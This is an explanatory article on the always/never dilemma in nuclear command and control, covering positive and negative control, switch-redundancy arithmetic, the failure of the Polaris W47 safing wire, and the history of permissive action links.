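# The always-never dilemma: making weapons that fire whenever authorized and never otherwise

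## What the always-never dilemma is

The always/never dilemma is the conflict between two demands that governments make of their nuclear weapons. The weapons must work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must not work at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of nuclear weapons in the United States, and students of nuclear strategy still use his term.

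Either demand is easy to meet alone. A government that stores its warheads in pieces at separate sites will hardly ever suffer an accidental nuclear explosion, but it will have nothing to fire back if an enemy strikes without warning. A government that gives every field commander complete, unlocked weapons can fire back, but it runs a greater risk of an accidental or unauthorized explosion. The demands conflict when applied to the same weapon because many steps that make it easier to fire with authorization also make it easier to fire by accident or without permission.

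In *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure, the US Department of Defense says a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Feaver argued that these two requirements conflict, and he and Giles David Arceneaux explain how in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). A leader who gives commanders in advance the means to fire lets the country answer an attack faster, but also removes layers of approval that could stop an unwanted launch. Close oversight restores those layers, but the force then responds more slowly, and an enemy has a better chance of destroying it or of killing the people who could order it to fire, which strategists call decapitation.

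Arceneaux and Feaver conclude that the dilemma forces every nuclear state to make tradeoffs. Feaver and Geers use weaker wording in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, where they write that "many" measures for the "always" side put the "never" side at risk, and the reverse. The difference matters because if this is true of many measures but not all, some safeguards might not reduce readiness. A government that accepts a dangerous weapon because it believes it has no choice may then have a badly designed weapon.

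The trade-off was recognized before it was called the always-never dilemma. Albert Wohlstetter's 1959 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" urged the United States to keep its forces alert, dispersed and mobile so they could survive a Soviet surprise attack and retaliate. As Narang and Sagan recall in their introduction, Wohlstetter warned that these measures would also raise the risk of an unintended war. He thought this added risk was significant, but smaller than the risk the measures removed.

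### What the two words cover

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, took up Feaver's phrase near the end of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of accidents and the organizations that run American nuclear weapons. In the passage, which Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the commands controlling the weapons had been "asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted them to be able to destroy an enormous variety of targets inside the Soviet Union at a moment's notice, at any hour of any day, whether the United States had struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. They also wanted there never to be a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that the commands did worse than the public knew at the time, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed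 their failures to the limits of what any organization can do, not to incompetence.

Taken literally, "always" and "never" both require a zero chance of failure, which no device or organization can achieve. In practice each word stands for an acceptable chance of failure, and the argument is about how small that chance has to be. The Department of Defense publishes some of the limits for "never". For example, in ordinary conditions, before a weapon has received its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.

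"Always" covers more than a warhead that works. At least four things have to go right:

- The weapon itself must function, which is what engineers mean by reliability.
- Enough of the force must survive whatever the enemy has already done to it.
- The order must get through to the people who hold the weapons.
- Those people must believe the order and carry it out.

All four conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If the order gets through only half the time, the system can't work more than half the time, even with perfect warheads, surviving missiles and willing crews. A government that spends heavily on making its warheads more reliable may therefore make almost no difference to the whole system if another condition fails far more often.

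At the last link, a government does not want blind obedience either. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, mention reports that captains of American ballistic missile submarines should make contact if they receive a launch order that seems out of place. At least one captain has indicated that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification. Such checks help guard against a false order but may delay a genuine one.

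"Never" covers two different dangers, accidents and unauthorized use. In an accident such as a lightning strike, fuel fire or aircraft crash, energy reaches the warhead without anyone directing it, and engineers can study what each event would do to the parts inside. Unauthorized use involves someone acting deliberately, possibly a person the military trained to fire the weapon, who will look for any gap the engineers left. Protection against one danger may do little against the other. An explosive that tolerates fire does not hinder a rogue crew, and a coded lock does not protect a warhead in a burning aircraft if the heat sets off the explosive directly.

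The "never" requirement does not rule out a strike that the legitimate leader orders because of a false alarm or because he has lost his mind. The order is still authorized, so a perfect command system would deliver it. Lewis and Tertrais open by asking what would happen if an American president went mad, and they think that even an irrational order might be obeyed in the middle of a crisis. Ordinary locks and safety switches cannot solve this problem, which is about who should hold the authority.

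Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than any other kind, and call the result a trilemma. This demand is separate from "never" because an officer who fires within the terms of an advance permission has broken no rule, and so hasn't violated "never", even though no elected leader made the decision at the time.

### Positive and negative control

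John Steinbruner, in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (1986), described the tension from the viewpoint of the organizations that run the weapons. He defined negative control as the aim of preventing the unauthorized use of even a single weapon, and positive control as the competing aim of making sure that an authorization can go out and that the people who receive it will carry it out. According to Vipin Narang (2020), a state that sets its balance of positive and negative control is deciding how to handle Feaver's always/never problem.

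Steinbruner noted that "negative control" was a label used by outside observers, not standard usage within the military. When the Department of Defense describes its weapons as "safe, secure, and under positive control", "positive control" refers to keeping secure hold of the weapon, which is much closer to what Steinbruner called negative control.

Negative control dominates in peacetime. Steinbruner said the elaborate procedures that enforce it had worked for more than twenty years. But a military that kept those procedures in place deep into a crisis would risk decisive defeat, because an enemy could destroy the central command and leave no one to authorize the surviving forces to fire. He thought fairly large numbers of individual weapons would probably survive an attack, but the organization that directed them would not. Estimates of how much of either superpower's arsenal it would have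 taken to incapacitate the other's command system ranged from 1 to 5 percent.

So a crisis shifts the balance from negative towards positive control. Part of the shift follows formal alert procedures, which planners write in advance. The rest is spontaneous, as commanders respond to the immediate circumstances of their own weapons. The operations are too many and too scattered for anyone at the centre to direct, and Steinbruner argued that nobody, "however wise he might be", could know the full effect beforehand.

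Steinbruner's historical evidence comes from two crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American reconnaissance plane entered Soviet airspace without authorization, and the US Navy ran extensive operations against submarines that the committee managing the crisis had not known about in advance. During the Middle East war of 1973, American officials ordered an alert purely as a diplomatic signal and meant to keep it secret, apparently unaware that American forces cannot go on alert without the public finding out. Neither crisis led to an unauthorized launch or a nuclear war, and Steinbruner conceded that neither was directly relevant to the forces of 1986. The episodes support a narrower claim, that leaders lose track of some of what their forces are doing when those forces change their state of readiness quickly. That is worrying when the change is a loosening of controls on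 nuclear weapons. He advised concentrating on preventing such crises and not counting on managing them safely.

### Authority and ability

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish between authority, the legal right to order the use of nuclear weapons, and ability, the physical power to use them. Much public argument about "the button" blurs the two. In most nuclear-armed countries, and perhaps in all, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability. For example, a president may order a launch but needs a crew to fire the missile, and the crew has no right to fire it without an order.

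Scholars classify command systems by who is able to use the weapons. Under assertive control, the political leadership keeps that ability, so the weapons are unusable if an enemy cuts the leadership off. Under delegative control, the people who hold the weapons can use them without further action by the leadership. Arceneaux and Feaver place assertive control on the "never" side because it guards against both accident and unauthorized use, but slows mobilization. Delegative control favours "always" because it allows faster mobilization, though it guards less well against accident and unauthorized use.

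The two types are ideals, and real states fall between them or move from one toward the other. Someone low in the chain of command has to fire the weapon, so any state that intends to strike must hand over the ability at some point. Arceneaux and Feaver therefore think it more useful to ask when a state does this, whether in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. The timing affects other states too. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has formally crossed a red line.

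The person with authority to use a weapon may not be able to use it, and others may be able to use it without authority. A president whose communications have failed still has authority but cannot get an order to the crews. In a fully delegative system, a crew can fire without an order, and little except its professionalism prevents that. A coded lock, or permissive action link, addresses the crew's case by making the weapon unusable until a code arrives. Predelegation addresses the president's case by giving commanders permission in advance to use weapons in stated circumstances.

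Predelegation works only if commanders receive the ability to order a launch along with the authority. They need predelegation when they can no longer reach the political leadership, so they must already hold everything that a legitimate launch order requires. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with this authority can also make an illegitimate order look legitimate to everyone further down the chain of command. The limits on that authority are legally binding, but nothing physically enforces them.

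The most common way to guard the ability to fire a weapon is to divide it between people. Under the two-person rule, no individual can take a given step alone. Lewis and Tertrais list several forms: two people make a gesture at the same moment, each enters half of a code, a second official verifies the order, or one chain of command handles the launchers and another the warheads. In every form, two people must agree before anything happens, so either can stop it.

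### The arithmetic of switches

Suppose that one switch stands between a weapon's battery and its detonators. When the order comes, the switch fails to close 1 time in 100, and the weapon is a dud. When no order has come, the switch closes anyway 1 time in 100. (For a real weapon one would have to say over what period, or in what kind of accident. The sums come out the same.)

If two such switches are wired in series, current flows only if both close. On command, both close with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the weapon is a dud 1.99% of the time, nearly twice as often as with one switch. It fires wrongly only if both switches close wrongly, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If the switches are wired in parallel, either one can fire the weapon, and the two rates are reversed, with 0.01% duds and 1.99% wrong firings.

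This is the always/never dilemma in its simplest form, where each arrangement makes one error rarer and the other more common. Even here the tradeoff is uneven, since the series pair cuts wrong closures a hundredfold while doubling the duds.

Four switches remove the conflict by making both errors far rarer than they were with the single switch. They are wired as two series pairs, connected in parallel. The weapon is a dud only if both pairs fail to close, which happens with probability 0.0199 × 0.0199, or about 0.04%. It fires wrongly if at least one pair closes wrongly, and the probability of that is about 0.02%.

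| Arrangement | Switches | Duds | Wrong closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two in series | 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two in parallel | 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two series pairs, in parallel | 4 | about 0.04% | about 0.02% |
| Two parallel pairs, in series | 4 | about 0.02% | about 0.04% |
| Two series pairs in parallel, with each switch replaced by another such group of four | 16 | about 0.00006% | about 0.000008% |

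Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved the general result for relays, which are switches that an electrical signal opens or closes. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956) shows that a designer who has enough relays and arranges them properly can build a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable the relays are. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) describes their idea as replacing a single relay with a network of relays that has one way in and one way out. The last row of the table uses composition, a technique that *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* (2019) also credits to them. In composition, the designer replaces each relay in a larger network with a network that improves on one relay, and repeats this for as many rounds as resources allow.

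A formula makes it easier to see what is going on. Let *p* be the probability that any one switch is closed. A series pair is closed with probability *p*², and the group of four is closed with probability

*h*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*²)² = 2*p*² − *p*⁴.

The same formula gives the probability that the group closes on command, using *p* = 0.99, and the probability that it closes without a command, using *p* = 0.01. The group raises probabilities above about 0.62 and lowers those below it. At *p* ≈ 0.62, the group closes exactly as often as a single switch. The choice of network therefore depends on how reliable the switches are. If each switch closed on command only 60% of the time, this group of four would produce slightly more duds than one switch alone, and the designer would have to start with a network that has more parallel paths.

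### When the conflict is a real trade

If a designer can reduce both errors by rearranging or adding parts, a weapon that is both dangerous and unreliable, or that is safe only because it produces more duds, may just be poorly designed. But the assumptions behind Moore and Shannon's result are worth checking before concluding that a particular conflict between safety and reliability was unnecessary.

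Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is valid only if one switch's failure makes the other's no likelier. Suppose that one wrong closure in ten has a shared cause, such as a fire that melts every switch at once or a manufacturing fault common to all four. The shared cause then closes the whole group 0.1% of the time, however the switches are wired. The group's total rate of wrong closures is about 0.12%, roughly six times the figure in the table, and adding more switches would not bring it below 0.1%. Identical parts from one production line, in one casing, are especially likely to fail together. People may be no better, since two officers who had the same training and read the same forged message may well make the same mistake. A second barrier helps if it fails for different reasons. This is part of the thinking behind strong links, the switches that modern warheads use to block firing energy until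 they receive a signal that no accident is likely to imitate.

Spare parts also make failures harder to detect. A parallel pair with one dead switch still passes a test of the whole circuit, so a designer who wants to rely on the spare needs a way to test each switch separately.

High reliability can require a very large number of components. The mathematician John von Neumann had proved a parallel result for computers built from unreliable components, and *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) reports one of his estimates. Reducing a component's error rate from one in 200 operations to one in a hundred billion billion would take a redundancy of 60,000 to 1. His case was harder than the relay one in one important respect. When several unreliable machines vote on an answer, the component that counts the votes is also unreliable, so the count can be wrong too. In the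 relay network the wiring does the counting, and the calculations above treat the wiring as perfect.

Redundancy is sometimes the cheaper option. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), a Bell Laboratories paper, argues that in large digital systems, perfecting every part may be uneconomical when a few spares would do. Using four switches in place of one costs little almost anywhere. But a warhead has to fit on a missile, so every kilogram of protection reduces range or explosive power. The Department of Defense says that designers weigh safety features against performance, and that for this reason not all warhead types have every available feature, although it maintains that all of them meet its safety criteria. Once a design has used up its budget of weight, space or money, adding protection means giving up something else, at least until somebody enlarges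 the budget or finds a lighter part.

The last requirement is that the switch respond differently when there is a command and when there isn't. This is easy to miss because relays nearly always satisfy it. In the formula, *h* depends only on *p*, so if a switch is as likely to be closed without a command as with one, then so is any network built from such switches, however large.

The hardest case for a command system is probably a loss of communication. If a missile crew's line to the capital goes dead, the crew may be unable to tell whether a cable has broken or the government has been destroyed. It should wait in the first case and perhaps fire in the second. Adding more officers to the crew does not help, since they all hear the same silence. A second line might help if it runs by a different route and fails for different reasons. If every line is dead, someone has to have decided beforehand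 whether the country would rather risk firing because of a broken cable or failing to fire after its government is destroyed.

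## The Polaris W47 warhead, whose safety wire stopped it from firing

The W47 was the nuclear warhead on the early versions of Polaris, the first ballistic missile that American submarines carried. The US Navy took Polaris to sea in 1960. Each submarine carried sixteen missiles with one warhead apiece. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, could not make the W47's basic design safe in an accident, so it added a mechanical device that blocked a nuclear explosion until the warhead was ready to fire. As the warheads aged, the device began to stick, and for part of the 1960s a large fraction of the warheads would have been duds.

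### An unsafe core and a ban on testing

A thermonuclear warhead such as the W47 explodes in two stages. In the first, the primary, ordinary high explosive squeezes a core of fissile material until a chain reaction takes off, and the energy released ignites the second stage. The firing system sets off the explosive so that it squeezes the core evenly. A fire, a bullet or a crash is more likely to set it off at a single point, which squeezes the core unevenly. Engineers call a warhead one-point safe if it then produces no significant nuclear yield. *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, an October 1961 report by Sandia Corporation, which developed the arming and firing systems of American warheads, gives the limit on that yield as the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive.

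The usual account is that Livermore ran a safety test of this kind on the W47's primary shortly before the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958, and got a nuclear yield. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), who all held senior posts at Livermore, do not mention that test in the W47 entry of *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, but their account is consistent with it. They write that the laboratory had been unable to make the warhead one-point safe by design before the moratorium, which lasted until 1961 and prevented the tests needed to develop a safe version.

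Livermore chose to keep the primary and add the mechanical device. It could instead have delivered an unsafe warhead, or waited for testing to resume, leaving the new submarines without warheads.

The B28 bomb had a similar problem. Soon after the moratorium began, analysts realized that earlier safety tests had not covered the worst case. This concern effectively grounded the bomb, at a time of high international tension, until weapon scientists switched production to a safer design. They could do this during the moratorium because an earlier nuclear test had provided the data they needed. Livermore evidently had no such replacement ready for the W47.

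### A part that had to stay put and then move

Miller and colleagues call the added part only a "mechanical safing device". Unofficial histories describe it as a wire of neutron-absorbing material that sat inside the core while the warhead was in storage. A chain reaction continues only if neutrons from each fission cause further fissions, and the wire absorbed enough of them to prevent that. A mechanism pulled the wire out during arming.

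*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) provides some official support for this description. It reprints a March 1967 letter from Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager, who does not name the W47 but writes that arming a mechanically safed weapon involves extracting the safing material.

One way a device like this can fail is that the wire comes out too early. The warhead then loses its protection, and an accident can again produce a nuclear yield. Sandia Corporation pointed out in 1961 that designers therefore also had to keep the safing device from operating by mistake, in addition to keeping the weapon from arming electrically by mistake.

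Stevens gives an example from 1967, when Livermore was preparing Project Gasbuggy, an experiment in releasing natural gas with an underground nuclear explosion. Livermore proposed removing the explosive's mechanical protection at the surface, before lowering the explosive down the hole. Bob Reed, Sandia's member of the safety group, objected, and the test was delayed while engineers made the changes needed to remove the protection underground.

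The W47 was prone to failing when it was supposed to fire. Its safing mechanism corroded, and in many of the warheads that Livermore sampled, the mechanism would not finish arming. In the unofficial accounts, the wire had grown brittle and could snap or jam, leaving absorber in the core. Miller and colleagues write that the sampling indicated that "a large fraction" of all W47s were duds, and that the number was increasing as the warheads aged.

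The wire was in effect one more switch in series. Adding a second path in parallel would not have helped much, because a spare motor could have replaced a failed one but would have pulled on the same corroded wire.

Livermore found no workable way to fix the mechanism, so it replaced the entire primary with one it knew to be one-point safe without mechanical help. The moratorium had prevented this repair earlier, but testing had resumed by then, and the laboratory carried out a nuclear test to certify the new design.

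### How many warheads were duds

Many accounts say, usually without a source, that 75% of one variant of the W47 was unusable in 1966. Miller and colleagues give neither a percentage nor a year. Howard's letter gives no percentage either, though its date is consistent with 1966. He was writing to the physicist Edward Teller, who chaired an Air Force committee set up after a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in January 1966. The committee wanted the government to study mechanical safing and, if it proved feasible, to fit it to every nuclear bomb. Howard warned Teller that the people he had to persuade had recently seen painful evidence of how much existing mechanical safing systems reduced reliability.

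So the official evidence confirms a serious fault, probably one that was fresh in people's minds by early 1967, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the 75% figure. That figure may well be right, but it should be given with its date and variant, because the number of duds was rising and 75% of one variant is a smaller share of all W47s.

A successful live firing in May 1962 is only weak evidence against a high dud rate. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the submarine USS Ethan Allen launched a Polaris from the stockpile, and its warhead exploded as intended about 1,000 miles away. Some unofficial accounts claim that technicians had modified the warhead beforehand. Even without modification, a single shot would succeed half the time if half of all warheads were duds, and the corrosion had several more years to progress after 1962.

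Inspecting a sample is a better way to find a fault like this, but a small sample can easily miss a fault that spreads with age until many warheads have it. If half the warheads are duds, a random sample of ten will contain at least one dud 99.9% of the time. If only 5% are duds, the sample will contain none about 60% of the time.

### What a shared defect does to one submarine

Suppose a submarine's sixteen missiles all launch and fly perfectly, so that only the warheads can fail. If the warheads fail independently, the number that work will usually be close to the average. At a dud rate of 50%, for example, eight work on average, and all sixteen fail only once in 65,536 cases.

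Now suppose the warheads share a defect. In the extreme case, they all came from one batch, and either all are duds or none are. A 50% dud rate then still means an average of eight duds, but there is an even chance that all sixteen of the submarine's missiles are useless.

| Dud rate | Average that work, in both cases | All 16 fail: independent | All 16 fail: shared | Two missiles aimed at one target both fail: independent | Two missiles aimed at one target both fail: shared |
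|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | about 1 in 4 billion | 25% | about 6% | 25% |
| 50% | 8 | about 1 in 65,000 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | about 1% | 75% | about 56% | 75% |

The last two columns show why shared defects matter to planners, who ordinarily guard against duds by aiming two missiles at an important target. At a 25% dud rate, the second missile cuts the chance of failure from 25% to about 6% if the failures are independent, but it doesn't help if both warheads share the defect.

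The real W47 fell between these cases, since some of the sampled warheads armed properly and others did not, but a shared cause, corrosion, made every warhead more likely to fail as it aged. Suppose corrosion has made either 25% or 75% of the warheads duds, and the two are equally likely, so the average dud rate is again 50%. If the rate were known to be 50% and failures were independent, four or fewer of the sixteen would work about 4% of the time. With the rate uncertain, that happens about 32% of the time.

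A second submarine carrying warheads of the same type and age would have been a poor backup, though the United States also had bombers and land-based missiles.

### More testing, or better testing first

By 1987 the W47 had become evidence in an argument about banning nuclear tests. Six members of Congress asked Livermore to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether past faults proved the need for nuclear explosive tests, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding old warheads would be enough. The laboratory agreed, but also had George Miller, who ran its defense systems work, prepare a separate analysis. Both reports are dated October 1987. *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1987) is an abridged version of a classified study. Miller's report to Congress is the one that describes the W47's fault.

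Miller and colleagues saw the W47 as one example of a general pattern. A third of the weapon designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases nuclear testing had revealed the problem. Most repairs did not need a new test to certify them, but they thought this was only because the people judging the repairs had years of test experience. They feared that this expertise could begin to fade within three to five years of a test ban, as they said it had during the moratorium.

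Kidder read the same history differently. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to an advocate of testing, he argued that the W47 and two other troubled warheads, the W45 and W52, had not been adequately tested before they entered the stockpile. He added that the government should identify and correct any other weapons in service that had not been thoroughly tested. On this view, the W47 is a much stronger argument against fielding a new design during a test ban than against keeping a proven one in service.

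Miller and colleagues answered that there is no such thing as a "thoroughly tested" nuclear weapon. A typical design gets fewer than ten nuclear tests, too few to cover every temperature, age and storage history. Their best example is the W80, a cruise missile warhead that had passed earlier nuclear tests and extensive non-nuclear ones, including some in the cold. In a nuclear test just before deployment, at the lowest temperature the warhead had to withstand, its primary produced only a small fraction of the expected yield, too little to ignite the second stage.

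The W80 is a better argument for continued testing than the W47. Inspection of sampled warheads revealed the W47's jammed mechanism without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear test of a new W47 would probably have succeeded, because the corrosion took years to develop. Non-nuclear ageing trials of the mechanism would have had a better chance of exposing the weakness early. Kidder therefore has the stronger case on the cause of this fault. Livermore used the device because it could not test a safer primary, and nobody had seen how this version would age. The repair gives Miller's side more support, since it relied on a nuclear test. The B28 shows that older test data could sometimes replace a new test, but only if the right data already existed.

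Weight is part of this dispute too. Miller and colleagues list the Defense Department's priorities for warhead designers, with nuclear safety first, size and weight second, and operational reliability fourth. A designer who can't satisfy all of them is supposed to give up some reliability before adding weight. Miller and colleagues accepted that heavier, more conservative warheads would probably need less testing, at a substantial cost in the missiles that carry them. Twenty years later the government was ready to make that exchange. Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* describes a 2007 plan for a replacement warhead that relaxed the limits on weight and ruled out a nuclear test before deployment. Officials chose the more cautious of two candidates, a Livermore design already supported by nuclear tests, but the United States never built it.

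Howard had suggested an alternative in his 1967 letter. Some warheads might need extra protection only in transit, and engineers could build the safety device for those into the shipping container. The missile would then carry neither the device's weight nor its risk of failure. This might work for a warhead kept in a silo, but it would not have suited the W47, which spent months at a time beside a crew and sixteen loaded rockets and needed protection throughout. Later designers kept the protection inside the warhead but looked for devices whose most likely failures would not interfere with firing.

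## Coded locks on American weapons and the Minuteman launch codes

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links (PALs), coded locks meant to prevent unauthorized use rather than the accidents that the W47's wire guarded against. The armed services worried that PALs would also produce duds, because of a missing message rather than a corroded part. Before PALs, presidents had maintained control by keeping the essential part of each weapon out of military hands.

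### Civilian custody of the cores

After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American military planned to use a third bomb on August 19, 1945. When President Harry Truman learned of the plan, he ordered his commanders to drop no more atomic bombs unless he personally agreed (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and put it in charge of the weapons.

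This arrangement was practical because the nuclear core of the early bombs was a separate capsule that a crew inserted before use. Without its capsule, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. According to Stevens, the military commanded the three national stockpile sites that opened between 1949 and 1952, and a fairly junior employee of the Commission lived at each one as a "resident guest" and kept the capsules. If the President wanted to use the weapons, he would order the Commission's chairman to release capsules to the service concerned.

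This was close to the simplest form of assertive control, and the services disliked it. According to Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians*, the military argued that weapons it did not hold might not be ready when it needed them, because another agency had to act between the President's order and the first takeoff. Truman refused to hand the weapons over in 1948, but custody passed to the services in stages over the following decade. Stevens writes that in late 1954 the government authorized storage sites staffed by the military, as it spread the weapons more widely and kept them at higher readiness.

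Civilians had been guarding the cores separately, but from 1957 American factories produced "sealed-pit" weapons with the core built in, so anyone who had the weapon also had its core. Stevens observes that this left no clear distinction between a weapon's peacetime and wartime configurations. Some Navy weapons had a removable component that the local commander could hold back until use, but the delay in replacing it became intolerable for the warheads on submarine missiles. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group added a standard warning to its proceedings that a knowledgeable saboteur could detonate any warhead the group had examined.

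### American weapons on allied aircraft

The problem was worst in Europe, where the United States had assigned nuclear weapons to the forces of its NATO allies. American officers were supposed to keep custody of the weapons, but some were already loaded on allied aircraft ready to take off at short notice. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites in December 1960 and came back very critical of what it saw. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a repost of a National Security Archive briefing book, the committee worried that the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on those aircraft.

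Sandia's engineers had already built a suitable device for another purpose. Many warheads contained a sensor that prevented arming until the weapon had experienced the motion of a real flight. A demolition charge doesn't fly, so it needed another distinctive signal. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew, who led weapons work at Los Alamos, heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. He then travelled to Europe as the committee's scientific adviser, and on his return he realized that the same switch could keep a weapon unusable until someone in authority supplied the pulses.

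On August 31, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President John Kennedy asked his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to have a task force give urgent attention to stronger control over the weapons in NATO, according to OpEdNews. Three high-level committees studied the matter in 1961 and early 1962. Stevens writes that some of them recommended no new hardware because their members thought ordinary security measures were enough. The services also objected to the device's name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on replacing "prescribed" with "permissive".

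The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's decision, National Security Action Memorandum 160, and the advice behind it from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest would cost $2.9 million and cover Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The largest, which Kennedy chose on June 6, 1962, would cost $23.4 million and cover every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American units and of aircraft carriers in European waters.

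According to some accounts, the installation was finished by September of that year. That is hard to believe, because Wiesner had estimated August 1964, and *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (United States National Security Council, 1963) gave the work top government priority as late as March 1963.

People still disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the aim was to keep control of weapons that allies held or an invading army might overrun, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He is probably right about what made the programme politically possible, but Wiesner's list of possible aims was broader. It began with safeguarding weapons against a single "psychotic" individual, then included meeting the legal requirements of American control, preventing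 unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle, and protecting against seizure by an organized group or a foreign power. Wiesner thought the equipment would certainly deter the forces holding the weapons from using them without permission, but he did not think it could fully protect a seized weapon.

### What the lock does

A PAL stops the arming process until someone beside the weapon or in the aircraft enters a code sent by a higher headquarters. For the weapon to fire, the crew must still complete the remaining steps, and the warhead's other safety devices must operate.

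The first programme used two kinds of lock. Bombs and longer-range missile warheads received an electromechanical switch with a preset number. For weapons that engineers could not easily modify, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, or a protected safe for the plug. He proposed nothing for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that soldiers might carry close to the front.

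Later generations had longer codes and limited the number of wrong attempts. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) gives the categories:

| Category | Code | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 digits | no limit listed |
| B | 4 digits, enterable from the aircraft | limited in later versions |
| C | 6 digits, one code | limited, then the lock shuts |
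| D | 6 digits, several codes | limited, then the lock shuts |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | limited, then the lock shuts |

In the later categories, a headquarters can use different codes to unlock the weapon, put it into a training mode, or disable it.

Each improvement on the "never" side could in principle produce more duds, but the effect is small. Suppose an operator gets one digit in a thousand wrong. The operator will then enter a four-digit code incorrectly about 0.4% of the time and a twelve-digit code about 1.2% of the time. If the lock allows five attempts (an invented figure) and the mistakes are independent, an operator with the right code has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing all five. Someone guessing a twelve-digit code at random has five chances in a trillion of getting it right. The limit hurts a crew whose message contained the wrong code, because every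 attempt fails for the same reason.

The lock's position matters as much as its code. Wiesner wanted engineers to build an improved lock directly into the electronics of all future weapons, so that the option would always exist. Bellovin uses "PAL" only for a lock of this kind, inside the warhead's protective barrier. He calls a lock on the missile or its launching equipment a "use control system". Such a lock can prevent a launch, but it does not protect a warhead removed from the missile.

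The services took a long time to install PALs everywhere. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various short-range weapons still lacked them, and installing the rest took another two years.

### Whether a lock makes duds

The services feared that a crew with a valid order and a working weapon would be unable to fire because the number that unlocked it had been lost or an enemy had cut the link to headquarters. Wiesner conceded that without the number from higher headquarters the weapons "would of course not be operable". But he argued that the number could be sent wherever a "go code", the order to fire, could be sent. Any system of control presumably had to be able to transmit that order anyway.

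If a weapon is 95% reliable and its code arrives 90% of the time, the locked weapon fires in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. A crew that can fire without any message succeeds in 95% of cases, so the lock seems to reduce reliability by 9.5 percentage points.

But this comparison holds only if the second crew is allowed to fire without a message. If its orders are to wait for one, it can legitimately fire only in the 90% of cases when the order arrives, so its figure is also 85.5%. The other 9.5 points are unauthorized launches, which the lock is meant to prevent.

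| Arrangement | Authorized firings |
|---|---|
| No lock, crew may fire without a message | 95% |
| No lock, crew must wait for an order | 85.5% |
| Lock, code always arrives with the order | 85.5% |
| Lock, code arrives with the order but is unreadable 1 time in 100 | 84.6% |
| Lock, code comes by a separate link that also works 90% of the time | 77.0% |

So the loss depends mostly on how headquarters sends the code. It is nearly zero if headquarters includes the code in the order and substantial if it sends the code separately. The lock can also prevent legitimate firings when a commander has predelegated permission to fire. If such permission applied in a fifth of the cases where the message failed, the lock would prevent 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1.9% of legitimate firings. The government could avoid this by giving the same commander the codes in advance, but then the lock would no longer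 restrain that commander.

General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has said that President Bill Clinton's authorization codes were lost for months (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Those codes identify the President and do not unlock a weapon, but the episode suggests that peacetime carelessness can threaten a code as much as an enemy attack can. Communication links can also fail in peacetime. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that a launch control center in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes in October 2010. Removing the coded locks would not have let the crew launch those missiles, because the crew's link to them had failed.

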